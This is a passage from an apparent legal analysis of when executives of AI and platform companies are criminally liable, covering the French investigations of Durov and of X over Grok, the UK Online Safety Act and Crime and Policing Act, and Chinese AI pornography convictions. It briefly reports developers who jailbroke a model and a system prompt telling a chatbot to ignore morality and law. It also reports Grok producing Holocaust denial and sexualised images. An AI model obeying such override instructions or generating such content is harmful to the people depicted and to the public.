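On day 1, the chief executive of the company with the image tool has committed none of these offences, because each requires knowledge or intent. From day 10, the chief executive knows that users are making sexual pictures of real people, but users commit their offence by showing the pictures to others. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that at least one user did so and that the chief executive knew this was happening. That evidence is easy to find if the tool posts directly to a social network and harder to find if it delivers pictures privately.

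After the refusal on day 20, keeping the tool online looks like knowing assistance. The chief executive's motive, which was only to keep the 5% of usage, is no defence. A delegation of powers would not help either, because the chief executive made the decision personally.

### From preliminary inquiry to trial

A French case against an executive usually begins with a preliminary inquiry, in which the prosecutor directs the police. If the case is complex, the prosecutor then opens a judicial investigation led by independent investigating judges. The judges can place a suspect under formal investigation if they find serious or consistent evidence that the suspect took part in the offence. They must normally give the suspect a chance to respond first.

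Formal investigation gives the suspect's lawyers access to the case file and allows a judge to impose conditions such as bail or a travel ban. The judges eventually drop the case or send it to trial. English-language news reports often describe a suspect under formal investigation as "charged", which makes a conviction sound closer than it is.

### Pavel Durov and Telegram

Police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, at Le Bourget airport outside Paris in August 2024. He spent four days in detention. Judges then placed him under formal investigation, set bail at €5 million and banned him from leaving the country, as Fortune's *French prosecutors charge Telegram founder Pavel Durov with ‘complicity’ in illegal acts* (2024) reported.

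Most of the suspected offences were complicity in what Telegram's users did, including possessing and distributing sexual images of children, dealing drugs, organised fraud and supplying hacking tools. Prosecutors also alleged complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions as part of an organised group, an offence under article 323-3-2 that then carried a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a €500,000 fine. A separate suspicion concerned Telegram's own refusal to give the authorities information they had requested.

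This refusal is probably the most important part of the case. Noude recounts that Telegram ignored official requests from French investigators while images of child abuse circulated on its channels. Ignoring such requests can itself be an offence, and it helps to prove knowledge because each request gave the company notice of a suspected crime. The Google executives in Italy were in a far better position because they didn't know about the bullying video while it was online. Prosecutors will still need evidence that Durov knew of the requests or chose to ignore them, since a letter to Telegram does not prove that he read it.

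Durov has argued that prosecuting a chief executive for crimes other people commit on his platform is misguided. He is right that French law does not make him answerable for every user's offences, so the case against him depends largely on what he personally knew and decided.

Judges relaxed the restrictions on Durov in stages. From July 2025 he could spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, where Telegram has its headquarters, according to eNCA's *France lifts travel ban on Telegram founder Durov*. On 10 November 2025 they ended the travel ban and his regular visits to a police station, as Bloomberg Law's *Telegram CEO’s French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025) reported. By then Telegram was cooperating more with the police. Durov remained under formal investigation, and heise's *Telegram founder* described the next steps as unclear.

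### X and Grok

Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, traces the investigation to 12 January 2025, when Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, complained about changes to X's recommendation algorithm and Musk's personal interventions in running the platform. A cybersecurity director in the civil service also complained that a change to the algorithm had brought a surge of hateful content. In July 2025 prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into X and its senior managers. X said it had not agreed to their demands, which included access to its algorithm and to real-time data on all users' posts.

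Prosecutors later widened the case because of Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built and made available on X. In a French-language post, Grok described the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau as designed for disinfection against typhus, a familiar claim among Holocaust deniers. Grok later posted a correction, according to *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026). Prosecutors began looking into Grok's posts in November 2025.

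In late December and early January, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children at users' request. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed on 2 January 2026 that the authorities would investigate. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but Hendrix notes that the restrictions were only partly effective in later tests.

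Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, which neither attended. At the time of the search, prosecutors said they aimed to make X comply with French law, but in March they suggested to the American authorities that someone might have deliberately orchestrated the controversy over Grok's sexual images to raise the value of X and xAI. Proof that Musk did so would be evidence of purpose as well as knowledge, but prosecutors have published no such proof.

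On 6 May 2026 the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation into nine charges. It asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and the companies X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI under formal investigation. Reuters reported that if they did not respond to a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect.

| What the charge mainly rests on | Charges |
|---|---|
| Users' acts | Complicity in possessing sexual images of children and in distributing them as an organised group |
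| | Running an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as an organised group |
| Handling of data and computer systems | Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means |
| | Processing personal data without adequate security |
| | Fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, as an organised group |
| | Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence |
| | Falsifying the operation of a computer system, as an organised group |
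| The AI system's output | Distributing sexual content generated by an algorithm that shows a real person without consent |
| | Denying crimes against humanity, with the help of Grok |

The charges over users' conduct and those over AI output overlap somewhat. Grok may have generated some of the sexual images of children, which would make the complicity charge partly about AI output. The deepfake charge also involves users' conduct, because users asked for the images.

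Only two of the nine charges mainly concern what Grok produced, and these are hard to bring against Yaccarino because she left X in July 2025, months before the Holocaust-denial posts and sexual images that led prosecutors to widen the case. Any case against her would have to rely mainly on users' conduct or on the data charges.

Musk was in charge throughout. By early January he almost certainly knew about the images, since prosecutors and news organisations around the world were discussing them. X announced restrictions twelve days after the prosecutors' confirmation on 2 January. Musk's actions in that period matter more than his job title, because prosecutors must connect him personally with a decision to launch the feature or keep it running.

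The charge of falsifying a computer system, which appears to come from the original complaints about the algorithm, has a different weakness. Parliament wrote this offence mainly to punish hackers, so X can argue that a company is entitled to change its own software.

X has denied any wrongdoing, calling the investigation politically motivated and the allegations "baseless", and Musk called the search a "political attack". The political objection is somewhat persuasive against the algorithm charges, because the first complaint came from a politician in the president's party and concerned X's effect on public debate. It is much less persuasive against the charges over Grok, because anyone could see Grok's posts and pictures. Hendrix makes a similar point about the claim that the allegations are baseless. But public evidence of what Grok produced does not prove that any particular executive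 committed a crime.

The judges had apparently not granted the request by late August. Johanna Brousse, the cybercrime prosecutor who had also led the investigation of Durov, was still pressing for it then and made her case in a book due out on 2 September, according to Noude.

### Does the hosting exemption cover Grok's own posts?

The hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act protects a service that stores information provided by its users. The protection applies as long as the service does not know that particular content is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. The Ministère de la Justice likewise defines hosting as storing information supplied by users, and gives social networks as an example.

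This definition clearly covers a photograph that a user uploads to X. It also covers a picture that the user made with Grok, saved and later posted, at least for X's role in storing the post. It applies much less well to a post that Grok itself writes and publishes, because the user provided only the request. For example, the company's own model composed the sentence about disinfection at Auschwitz, and no user uploaded it.

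X's best reply is that Grok is a tool and its users are the real authors. xAI took a similar position in July 2026, when it sued a user for allegedly bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu* interprets the lawsuit as an attempt to present the company as a neutral supplier and place all responsibility on users.

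The argument is more convincing for some outputs than for others. A user who uploads a woman's photograph and asks Grok to undress her chooses the victim and the result, as they would with ordinary editing software, whereas someone who asks about Auschwitz and receives a false answer did not choose the falsehood or its wording. Even for the edited photograph, the user did not provide the part that makes it illegal, the naked body, which the model generated. The exemption therefore probably does not cover what Grok generates and posts, although neither the French courts nor the EU's Court of Justice had settled the question by the time prosecutors opened the judicial investigation.

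The exemption may also be shrinking for ordinary posts. In a 2011 case about eBay, the Court of Justice held that a service loses its protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the content. Wery (2026), in *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l’hébergeur*, finds that courts are becoming stricter about who qualifies as a host. Wery also asks, in *Les réseaux sociaux peuvent-ils encore prétendre être des « hébergeurs » ?* (2026), whether social networks built to hold their visitors' attention still qualify. In August 2026, unattributed press reports claimed that magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences. Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, treats the claim as unconfirmed and points out that such a move would break with a long-standing principle.

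Losing the exemption would remove one defence, but prosecutors would still have to prove Musk's own part in the offence and his state of mind. The exemption may matter less than it seems in a complicity case, because a host loses it by knowingly leaving specific illegal content online.

French press law could matter more for the Holocaust-denial charge. It can treat a publication's director as the main offender for what the publication prints or posts, even if somebody else wrote it. The rule is more lenient about users' comments if the director did not know about them before they appeared or removed them promptly after learning of them. If a court decided that X publishes Grok's posts rather than just hosting them, prosecutors could try to use the rule against whoever legally directs the publication. They would first have to persuade the court that a rule written for newspapers and broadcasters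 applies to a post that no human read before it appeared.

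## United Kingdom: offences for disobeying the regulator

Britain's main law on online harm, the *Online Safety Act 2023*, relies less on general rules of complicity than French prosecutors do. It requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. A company that neglects these duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The neglect is not in itself a crime for the company or its executives, but they can be prosecuted if they withhold information from Ofcom or disobey certain of its orders. The law firm RPC writes in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* that the Act does not introduce "wholesale criminal liability" for directors.

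### Information notices and the named manager

Ofcom can send a company an information notice, a binding demand for documents, data or answers (section 102). An AI company might have to hand over its test results and its safety team's reports. The notice can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies with the notice (section 103). For this purpose, a senior manager is someone with a significant role in deciding or managing how the company meets its duties under the Act. The company could therefore name its head of safety instead of its chief executive.

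Ignoring the notice is an offence under section 109, and the prosecution does not have to prove a particular state of mind. The law firm Kangs Solicitors explains that the company has a defence if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. Under the same section, it is also an offence to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom false information, to encrypt information so that Ofcom cannot understand it, or to destroy or alter information Ofcom has asked for. An executive who tells staff to delete a damaging report can personally commit the last of these offences, even if the company has not named them.

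Section 110 applies only to the named manager, who is guilty if the company commits one of these offences and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager can be guilty without having known about the offence. Managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them, or if they had been in the job too briefly to act on an unanswered notice. The maximum penalty for an information offence is two years in prison, a fine or both (section 113).

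### Confirmation decisions

If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has breached a duty, it can send a provisional notice of contravention (section 130). The company can then respond. If Ofcom still finds a breach, it issues a confirmation decision (section 132), which can impose a fine and order the company to take specified steps by a deadline.

Under section 138, disobeying such an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime only if the order concerns certain subjects, which were originally children's safety and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Children's safety includes keeping pornography and material that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children. The maximum penalty is again two years in prison, a fine or both. A company that defies an order about fraud or terrorist content can face a further fine, but it does not commit a crime under section 138.

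The offence applies to "a person to whom a confirmation decision is given", normally the company that provides the service. Executives become liable through section 202, which uses the British formula of consent, connivance or neglect. Consent and connivance both require the officer to know what the company is doing, but not to know that it is illegal.

Neglect is easier to prove. In a 2007 workplace safety case, the Court of Appeal held that a company officer could be guilty of neglect without knowing about a dangerous practice, if the circumstances should have prompted him to ask. However, in 1970 the High Court quashed the conviction of a gaming company's director who had reasonably left its licence to a colleague. A chief executive could rely on that case if a trusted deputy had been handling Ofcom's order and had reported that all was well, but it would be little help to one who never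 asked what had happened to the order.

Schedule 15 allows Ofcom to address a decision jointly to a company and an individual who controls it. That individual would then be a recipient of the decision and could arguably commit the section 138 offence directly, in which case prosecutors would not need to rely on section 202.

| Offence | Section | Who can commit it | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
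| Ignoring an information notice | 109 | The recipient, normally the company | None, but with a defence for those who could not comply in time |
| Giving Ofcom false information | 109 | Whoever gives it | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Encrypting, destroying or altering information | 109 | Whoever does it | Intention to keep it from Ofcom |
| Failing to prevent the company's information offence | 110 | The named senior manager | Failure to take all reasonable steps |
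| Disobeying certain confirmation decisions | 138 | The recipient, normally the company | No reasonable excuse |
| Being party to the company's offence | 202 | Directors, managers and similar officers | Consent, connivance or neglect |

### The revolt of January 2023

When the bill returned to the House of Commons in January 2023, its personal offences for executives were mainly about information. Nearly 50 Conservative MPs, led by Miriam Cates and Bill Cash, signed an amendment that would have made it a crime for a company to breach its duties to children. Senior managers who consented to the breach, connived at it or caused it by neglect would have faced up to two years in prison. Labour supported the amendment, so the government was likely to lose the vote.

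Michelle Donelan, the culture secretary, reached a deal with the rebels just before the debate. They withdrew their amendment, and she promised a narrower offence, modelled on a recent Irish law, for managers who consented to or connived at ignoring enforceable requirements. It would not apply to managers who had tried in good faith to comply. In April, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal liability of senior managers and other individuals* (2023) found that most of the personal offences in the bill still concerned information. The government added the promised offence, which became section 138, in the House of Lords that summer.

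The rebels lost on the most important point, which was when prosecutors could charge a manager. Their version would have allowed charges as soon as the company failed to protect children. Under the Act, Ofcom must first find a breach and issue an order, and the company must then disobey it. The rebels did better on the mental element, because section 202 covers neglect as well as the consent and connivance that Donelan had offered.

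### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Parliament added intimate images of adults three years later. On 19 February 2026, a few weeks after an outcry over Grok's sexual images, the prime minister announced that platforms would have to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The first version created no new offence, and Hanson (2026) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that Ofcom would enforce the rule with its existing powers. The government added a criminal offence in April after negotiating with Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for a stronger law.

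The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, and section 100, which contains the duty and the offence, has been in force since 29 June. The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a report that identifies the picture, gives contact details and declares that the report is true and made in good faith. The platform must then take the picture down as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours, along with any copies it identifies. Search engines have a matching duty to remove it from their results. The rule covers deepfakes because the sharing offence it depends on includes pictures that only appear to show a real person.

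A platform can refuse to remove a picture if it considers that the picture is not an illegal intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for them. The duty is to run proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline, so failing to remove one picture in time does not necessarily breach the duty.

The new offence, section 138(3A), is disobeying a confirmation decision about intimate images. It covers more than the 48-hour deadline for removing them, because Ofcom must also designate orders about a platform's wider failures, such as not reducing the risk that people will use it to share these images. An executive could therefore face prosecution over an order to redesign a feature as well as one to speed up removals.

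Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords on 16 April that senior executives "could be personally criminally liable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She was right, but the offence applies to the recipient of the decision and does not name executives, so prosecutors would charge the chief executive under the older rule on consent, connivance or neglect. A junior moderator who overlooks a report is not liable, being neither a recipient nor an officer.

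Section 250 of the same Act works in the opposite direction from section 202, making an organisation guilty of its senior managers' crimes. The two Acts also define a senior manager differently. Section 250 requires a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, so a head of compliance whom a company names in reply to an information notice may not be senior enough.

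### Chatbots outside the Act

None of these offences will matter to an AI company whose product is outside the Online Safety Act, as many chatbots are. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), Ofcom has confirmed that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets three conditions.

- Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another.
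- The chatbot does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers.
- It does not generate pornography.

The Act covers Grok's posts on X because X is a social network. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. DCMS, the government department responsible for online safety, acknowledges this in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) and accepts that two chatbots posing similar risks can be subject to different rules.

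Parliament rejected a separate offence for chatbots and instead gave ministers the power to close this gap by regulation. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act allows them to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit serious crimes. They can apply the existing duties on illegal content to AI services and give Ofcom the same enforcement powers over those services. The section took effect on 29 April, but it imposes no duties on AI companies until ministers make the regulations.

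On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power to close the gap. It proposes a new category of AI services that Ofcom would oversee, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until then, the executives of a standalone chatbot company face little risk of liability under section 138.

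The regulations may not extend every personal offence to AI services. The power to make them is aimed at illegal content, but much of what the Act keeps from children, such as ordinary pornography or posts promoting eating disorders, is legal for adults to see. Ministers could use the power to make it a crime to defy an order about AI-generated images of child abuse. It would be much harder to use it for an order about a chatbot's harmful advice to a teenager, unless the advice amounted to a crime such as encouraging suicide.

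### The image tool in the United Kingdom

Suppose the company with the image tool offers it as part of a social network. The chief executive commits none of these offences on day 1, day 10 or day 20, because Ofcom has not yet requested or ordered anything. The new offence of supplying an intimate-image generator may already apply, however. If Ofcom then demands the safety team's report and the chief executive deletes it, the chief executive immediately commits a crime. If Ofcom orders the company to install the fix and the chief executive refuses again, the company commits the section 138 offence, and the chief executive is also guilty because they consented to it. Losing 5% of usage is unlikely to count as a reasonable excuse.

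The Online Safety Act largely does not cover a standalone tool that sends each picture privately to the user who asked for it. But because the tool generates pornography, the company must still use age checks to keep children out. Under the Act, the chief executive could therefore go to prison for defying an order to check users' ages, but not for refusing to stop the tool from digitally undressing adults.

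### Ofcom's enforcement record

Ofcom has mostly fined small companies, many of them for failing to check users' ages. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for digitally undressing people in photographs, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for ignoring an information request. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information request (Ofcom, 2026). The provider has since introduced age checks. Later that month Ofcom opened an investigation into a much larger company, Aylo, which runs Pornhub.

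The smaller fines in these cases are more revealing for executives because Ofcom chose to impose them for ignoring information notices, which is also a crime unless the company has a defence. It made the same choice with the message board 4chan, which it fined £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests. No executive appears to have been prosecuted under the Act so far.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X over Grok's sexual images on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed the risks properly and protected people in Britain from illegal content. On 14 October Ofcom published an update on the investigation and on X's separate promise to deal faster with hate and terrorist content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X was reviewing users' reports more quickly, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively it removed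 illegal posts. DCMS's announcement on 8 December mentioned the Grok investigation but gave no outcome. Without a confirmation decision against X, its executives cannot have committed the section 138 offence over Grok.

Even the Act's supporters are disappointed. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) reports complaints that enforcement is a "paper tiger" and that Ofcom is too cautious, reads its powers too narrowly or has too few of them. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records a House of Lords hearing in November at which the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report. That report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. This is weak evidence about the personal offences, because Ofcom has barely begun to use the orders they depend on. In *The Online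 Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) does not expect the Act to be fully implemented until mid-2027.

### Clear notice and a slow procedure

Punishing executives for disobeying the regulator avoids most of the problems of tracing an AI system's output to one person. English law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act, but an order creates a clear duty. Prosecutors can produce the order, which states what the company had to do and by when, and emails showing who read it. They do not have to show that the executive's decision caused any particular picture, or that the executive foresaw what a particular user would do. This approach is also fairer to executives, who can dispute Ofcom's findings and correct the problem before they risk prison.

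These advantages depend on how precisely Ofcom words the order. If the order names a specific fix, a court can easily tell whether the executive installed it. But an order to stop a model from producing illegal pictures may be impossible to obey completely, since users will keep finding ways around the safeguards. The trial would then depend on whether the company had a reasonable excuse, and the jury would have to decide how much safety work was enough, which the order was supposed to settle.

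The more serious objection is that the threat of prison under section 138 gives executives a strong reason to obey Ofcom's orders but little reason to act before one arrives. The Grok investigation had been open for 275 days when Ofcom published its October update. A tool making 100 illegal pictures a day would make 27,500 in that time. The chief executive of the company responsible could refuse every fix the safety team proposed, then comply on the last day Ofcom allowed, without ever committing an offence under section 138. The company could still face a large fine for the original breach, and the chief executive might be liable under other laws.

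Ofcom could work somewhat faster, but it told the Lords committee that it must consult on its policies, base its decisions on solid evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond. Smith considers such safeguards unavoidable when Parliament leaves a regulator to work out so many of the rules. They matter even more when disobedience can lead to prison, because an executive could be convicted for disobeying a rushed order that they had good reason to think was wrong.

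The Crime and Policing Act deals more directly with online content advertising illegal knives and other weapons. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists personal liability for senior managers of online platforms among the Act's measures. The police can demand that a platform remove such content within 48 hours, without waiting for Ofcom to finish an investigation, and a manager can face a penalty if the platform does not comply. But the penalty is civil, and the government announced a maximum of £10,000 for the manager, which is unlikely to worry the head of a large technology company.

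## Crimes of building or supplying a harmful AI system

No one can commit the section 138 offence until Ofcom has issued an order. A law against making or supplying a harmful system can apply from the day the system is released, and prosecutors do not have to convict a user first. Courts in China have convicted AI developers in this way under a pornography offence that predates the technology.

### Alien Chat

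Alien Chat was a companion app where users chatted with AI characters. Its two developers created it in May 2023 and connected it to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration, according to Zhang's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (2026). They ranked the characters by popularity and rewarded the people who wrote them. In April 2024, after a user complained, police arrested both developers and the app closed. It had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. Their fees came to more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

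Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 (29%) obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had obscene chats, so this was an ordinary use of the app.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The best evidence against them was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users type anything. They had written in it that explicit sexual content was allowed and that the model could ignore morality, ethics and law. They reviewed the characters' backgrounds, but not what users typed or how the model replied.

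Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, gave a different account in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. Zhou said the client had edited the prompt to make the chatbot more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models already tended to give sexual replies. Zhou added that users steered the conversations, which were private. Zhou also thought the authorities should have warned the start-up first, since it had not built the underlying model.

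An expert could test the claim about the foreign models by running the same conversations with and without the disputed instructions. The defence asked for experiments on whether the prompt would necessarily lead to pornography. That test is too strict, because a prompt can cause many more obscene replies without making every reply obscene. The wording Zhou quoted also told the model to expect "explicit sexual content", which makes an innocent purpose hard to believe.

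Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued more persuasively that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography, yet nobody had charged the users. Complicity normally requires an offence by someone else. The court avoided this problem by treating the developers as the producers, so it did not matter whether the users had done anything illegal.

The authorities had difficulty classifying the crime. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, recounts that police opened the case as one of illegal use of information networks. Prosecutors then charged the developers with disseminating obscene material. The trial court convicted them of producing it instead, accepting that private chats lacked the features of dissemination. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, apparently taking a wider view of dissemination, convicted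 them of both producing and disseminating, and left the sentences unchanged. That judgment is final. Nobody seriously disputed what the app had produced, but the repeated changes of charge suggest that the old offence fits a chatbot badly.

### Six developers in Yuyao

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, China, has convicted six more developers, according to *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026). Their leader, surnamed Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. After finding a foreign erotic chatbot in July 2024, Zheng formed a team to build something similar. They jailbroke an existing model and launched their product on an overseas platform in January 2025. Users paid to chat with a character and then spent points on pictures.

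The product made more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, but earned only $24,000. Examiners judged over 9,000 images obscene in a random sample of 12,500 stills, or at least 72%. At that rate, about 266,000 of all the stills would be obscene.

The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output and had directly caused it. This reasoning is good for a product that produces obscene pictures nearly three times in four, but it would be weaker against a general image service, where much more of the harmful purpose comes from the user.

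The six received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, plus fines, and none appealed. They had earned about a twentieth as much as Alien Chat. Zhu Zhanglin, a judge on the case, said that "technical neutrality" does not protect developers who tamper with a model's safeguards. But Zhu also wanted courts to give less weight to the number of images when sentencing, because AI can produce them in bulk at a click, and to distinguish images generated privately on request from those distributed publicly.

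Prosecutors had evidence in both cases that they would rarely have against the head of a large AI company. The developers had deliberately removed a safeguard and charged users for the results, and in Alien Chat's case the written instructions survived. The teams were small, and the people who changed the model also ran the business, so prosecutors did not have to trace knowledge through several departments. The chief executive of a large company seldom writes a system prompt, and one who refuses a safety fix leaves the system unchanged rather than removing a safeguard.

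The Alien Chat court also cited China's rules on generative AI, under which a provider bears a producer's responsibility for what its system generates. Taken alone, this rule could cover any company whose model ever wrote something obscene. But the court applied it to people it had already found, based on the prompt, to have acted with intent, so the case is weak authority for convicting an executive who merely tolerated a fault.

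### Britain's image-generator offences

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates one offence for AI tools that generate child abuse images and another for AI tools that generate intimate images.

Under section 72 of the Act, it is a crime to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years. A supplier has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect. The maker has no such defence, presumably because people who make something for a particular use have that use in mind. As of July 2026, ministers had not brought the section into force.

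The Home Office says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It is aimed at offenders who take an off-the-shelf model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. A factsheet does not bind a court, but the words "for use" support the Home Office's reading, because a company that trains a model to draw almost anything has not made it for drawing child abuse, even if the model will do so when asked.

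Under the older law, creating a child abuse image is a crime even for someone checking whether a model can produce one. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* explains that this kept developers from testing their models. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to run such tests. It would be unfair to blame an executive for missing a fault that staff could not legally look for, but the executive has much less excuse if the company can get permission to test.

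The intimate-image offence, in section 99, has been in force since 29 June 2026 and is stricter. Makers and suppliers are guilty if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think they made or supplied the thing for use in generating intimate images, whatever they privately intended. The maximum sentence is three years. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explain that the offence covers apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people in the pictures consented.

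The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make such images without consent. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, describes this as strict liability with a reversed burden of proof. The departments consider it fair because the accused is best placed to show what precautions they took. That is reasonable for a company with test records and a safety team, but harder on a hobbyist who kept no notes.

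An executive is guilty of the company's offence under either section only if they consented to it or connived at it. Neglect is not enough, although it is under the Online Safety Act. Strangely, the wording of section 99 means that an engineer who builds the tool is a "person" who makes it and can be guilty without any guilty state of mind, while a chief executive charged over the company's offence must have known what the company was doing. Prosecutors can choose not to charge the engineer, but Parliament could have written the section so that they did not have to make that choice.

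A general image model with weak safeguards would probably be outside section 72. Under section 99, its maker's liability depends on "all the circumstances", which presumably include the advertising, the default settings and how customers use the product. A company that sells ordinary photo editing and blocks most sexual requests is supplying a photo editor, but a company that advertises the absence of filters is at greater risk of liability. Prosecutors could also define the "thing" narrowly, since it can be a service, so a feature for altering photographs might count as a generator even if the chatbot that contains it does not.

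### The image tool in China and Britain

The image-tool company's chief executive has done less than the Chinese developers, because nobody rewrote the tool's instructions to make it produce sexual pictures. After day 20, a Chinese prosecutor could argue that leaving the tool unrepaired to keep 5% of usage amounts to production for profit, but neither conviction was for failing to repair a tool.

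In Britain, section 99 could make the company guilty on day 1, since ignorance is no defence. The chief executive cannot consent to something they don't know about, so their risk begins on day 10. The refusal on day 20 is good evidence of consent, and it defeats the company's claim to have taken all reasonable steps. The prosecution must still show that a reasonable person would think the company supplied the tool for making sexual pictures. The 5% figure helps the defence because it suggests that customers mostly use the tool for something else.

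### The Lords' chatbot offence

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to create a much broader crime, choosing campaigners' proposals over the government's plan (Figueiredo, 2026, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing*). Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed one of the amendments, which contained three offences, each with a maximum of five years in prison (amendment text reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

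- Creating or supplying a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or violence, threatening national security or encouraging activity that endangers the public.
- Creating or supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk that it will produce such content.
- Identifying such a risk and failing to take steps to reduce it before releasing the chatbot to the public.

For users under 18, the Lords' amendments also covered pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, told the House that they would hold senior technology executives personally liable.

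Kidron argued that victims had no authority to turn to. The police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue, and Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints. She cited a test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting. She also complained that enforcement of the Online Safety Act had produced a single fine of £55,000. This understated Ofcom's record, which included a £1 million fine for the pornography company AVS Group in December 2025.

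The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 14 April, as Hansard's *Tuesday 14th April 2026* (2026) records. Instead of the new crimes, the government offered a report by the end of the year, alongside its power to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, said both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way. He argued that extending the existing Act would keep the rules coherent and let Parliament scrutinise them. Kidron replied that the promised regulations would offer neither enforcement nor redress, and asked the Lords to insist on their changes. The Act that became law on 29 April has no chatbot offence.

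The government was right about the first of the three offences. It required no mental element and set no minimum amount of harmful content, so a single forbidden reply would have been enough. Any chatbot that answers millions of messages a day will eventually produce one. If the Centre's results were typical, most leading chatbots would have been illegal as soon as the law took effect, and prosecutors would have had to choose which suppliers to charge. The phrase "activity which threatens public safety" is also too vague to justify a prison sentence.

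Those objections are much weaker against the other two offences. A company can decide whether to assess a risk and whether to act on what it finds, and an executive can know whether it did so. These two offences resemble the offences of irresponsible design and testing that Abbott and Sarch recommend. Parliament could have kept them and dropped the first. But the duty to reduce risks needed better drafting. It applied only to steps before release, so an executive who learned of a danger ten days after release and refused to fix it might have escaped liability.

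### Purpose-built and general-purpose systems

These laws differ in how they connect a system to the harm.

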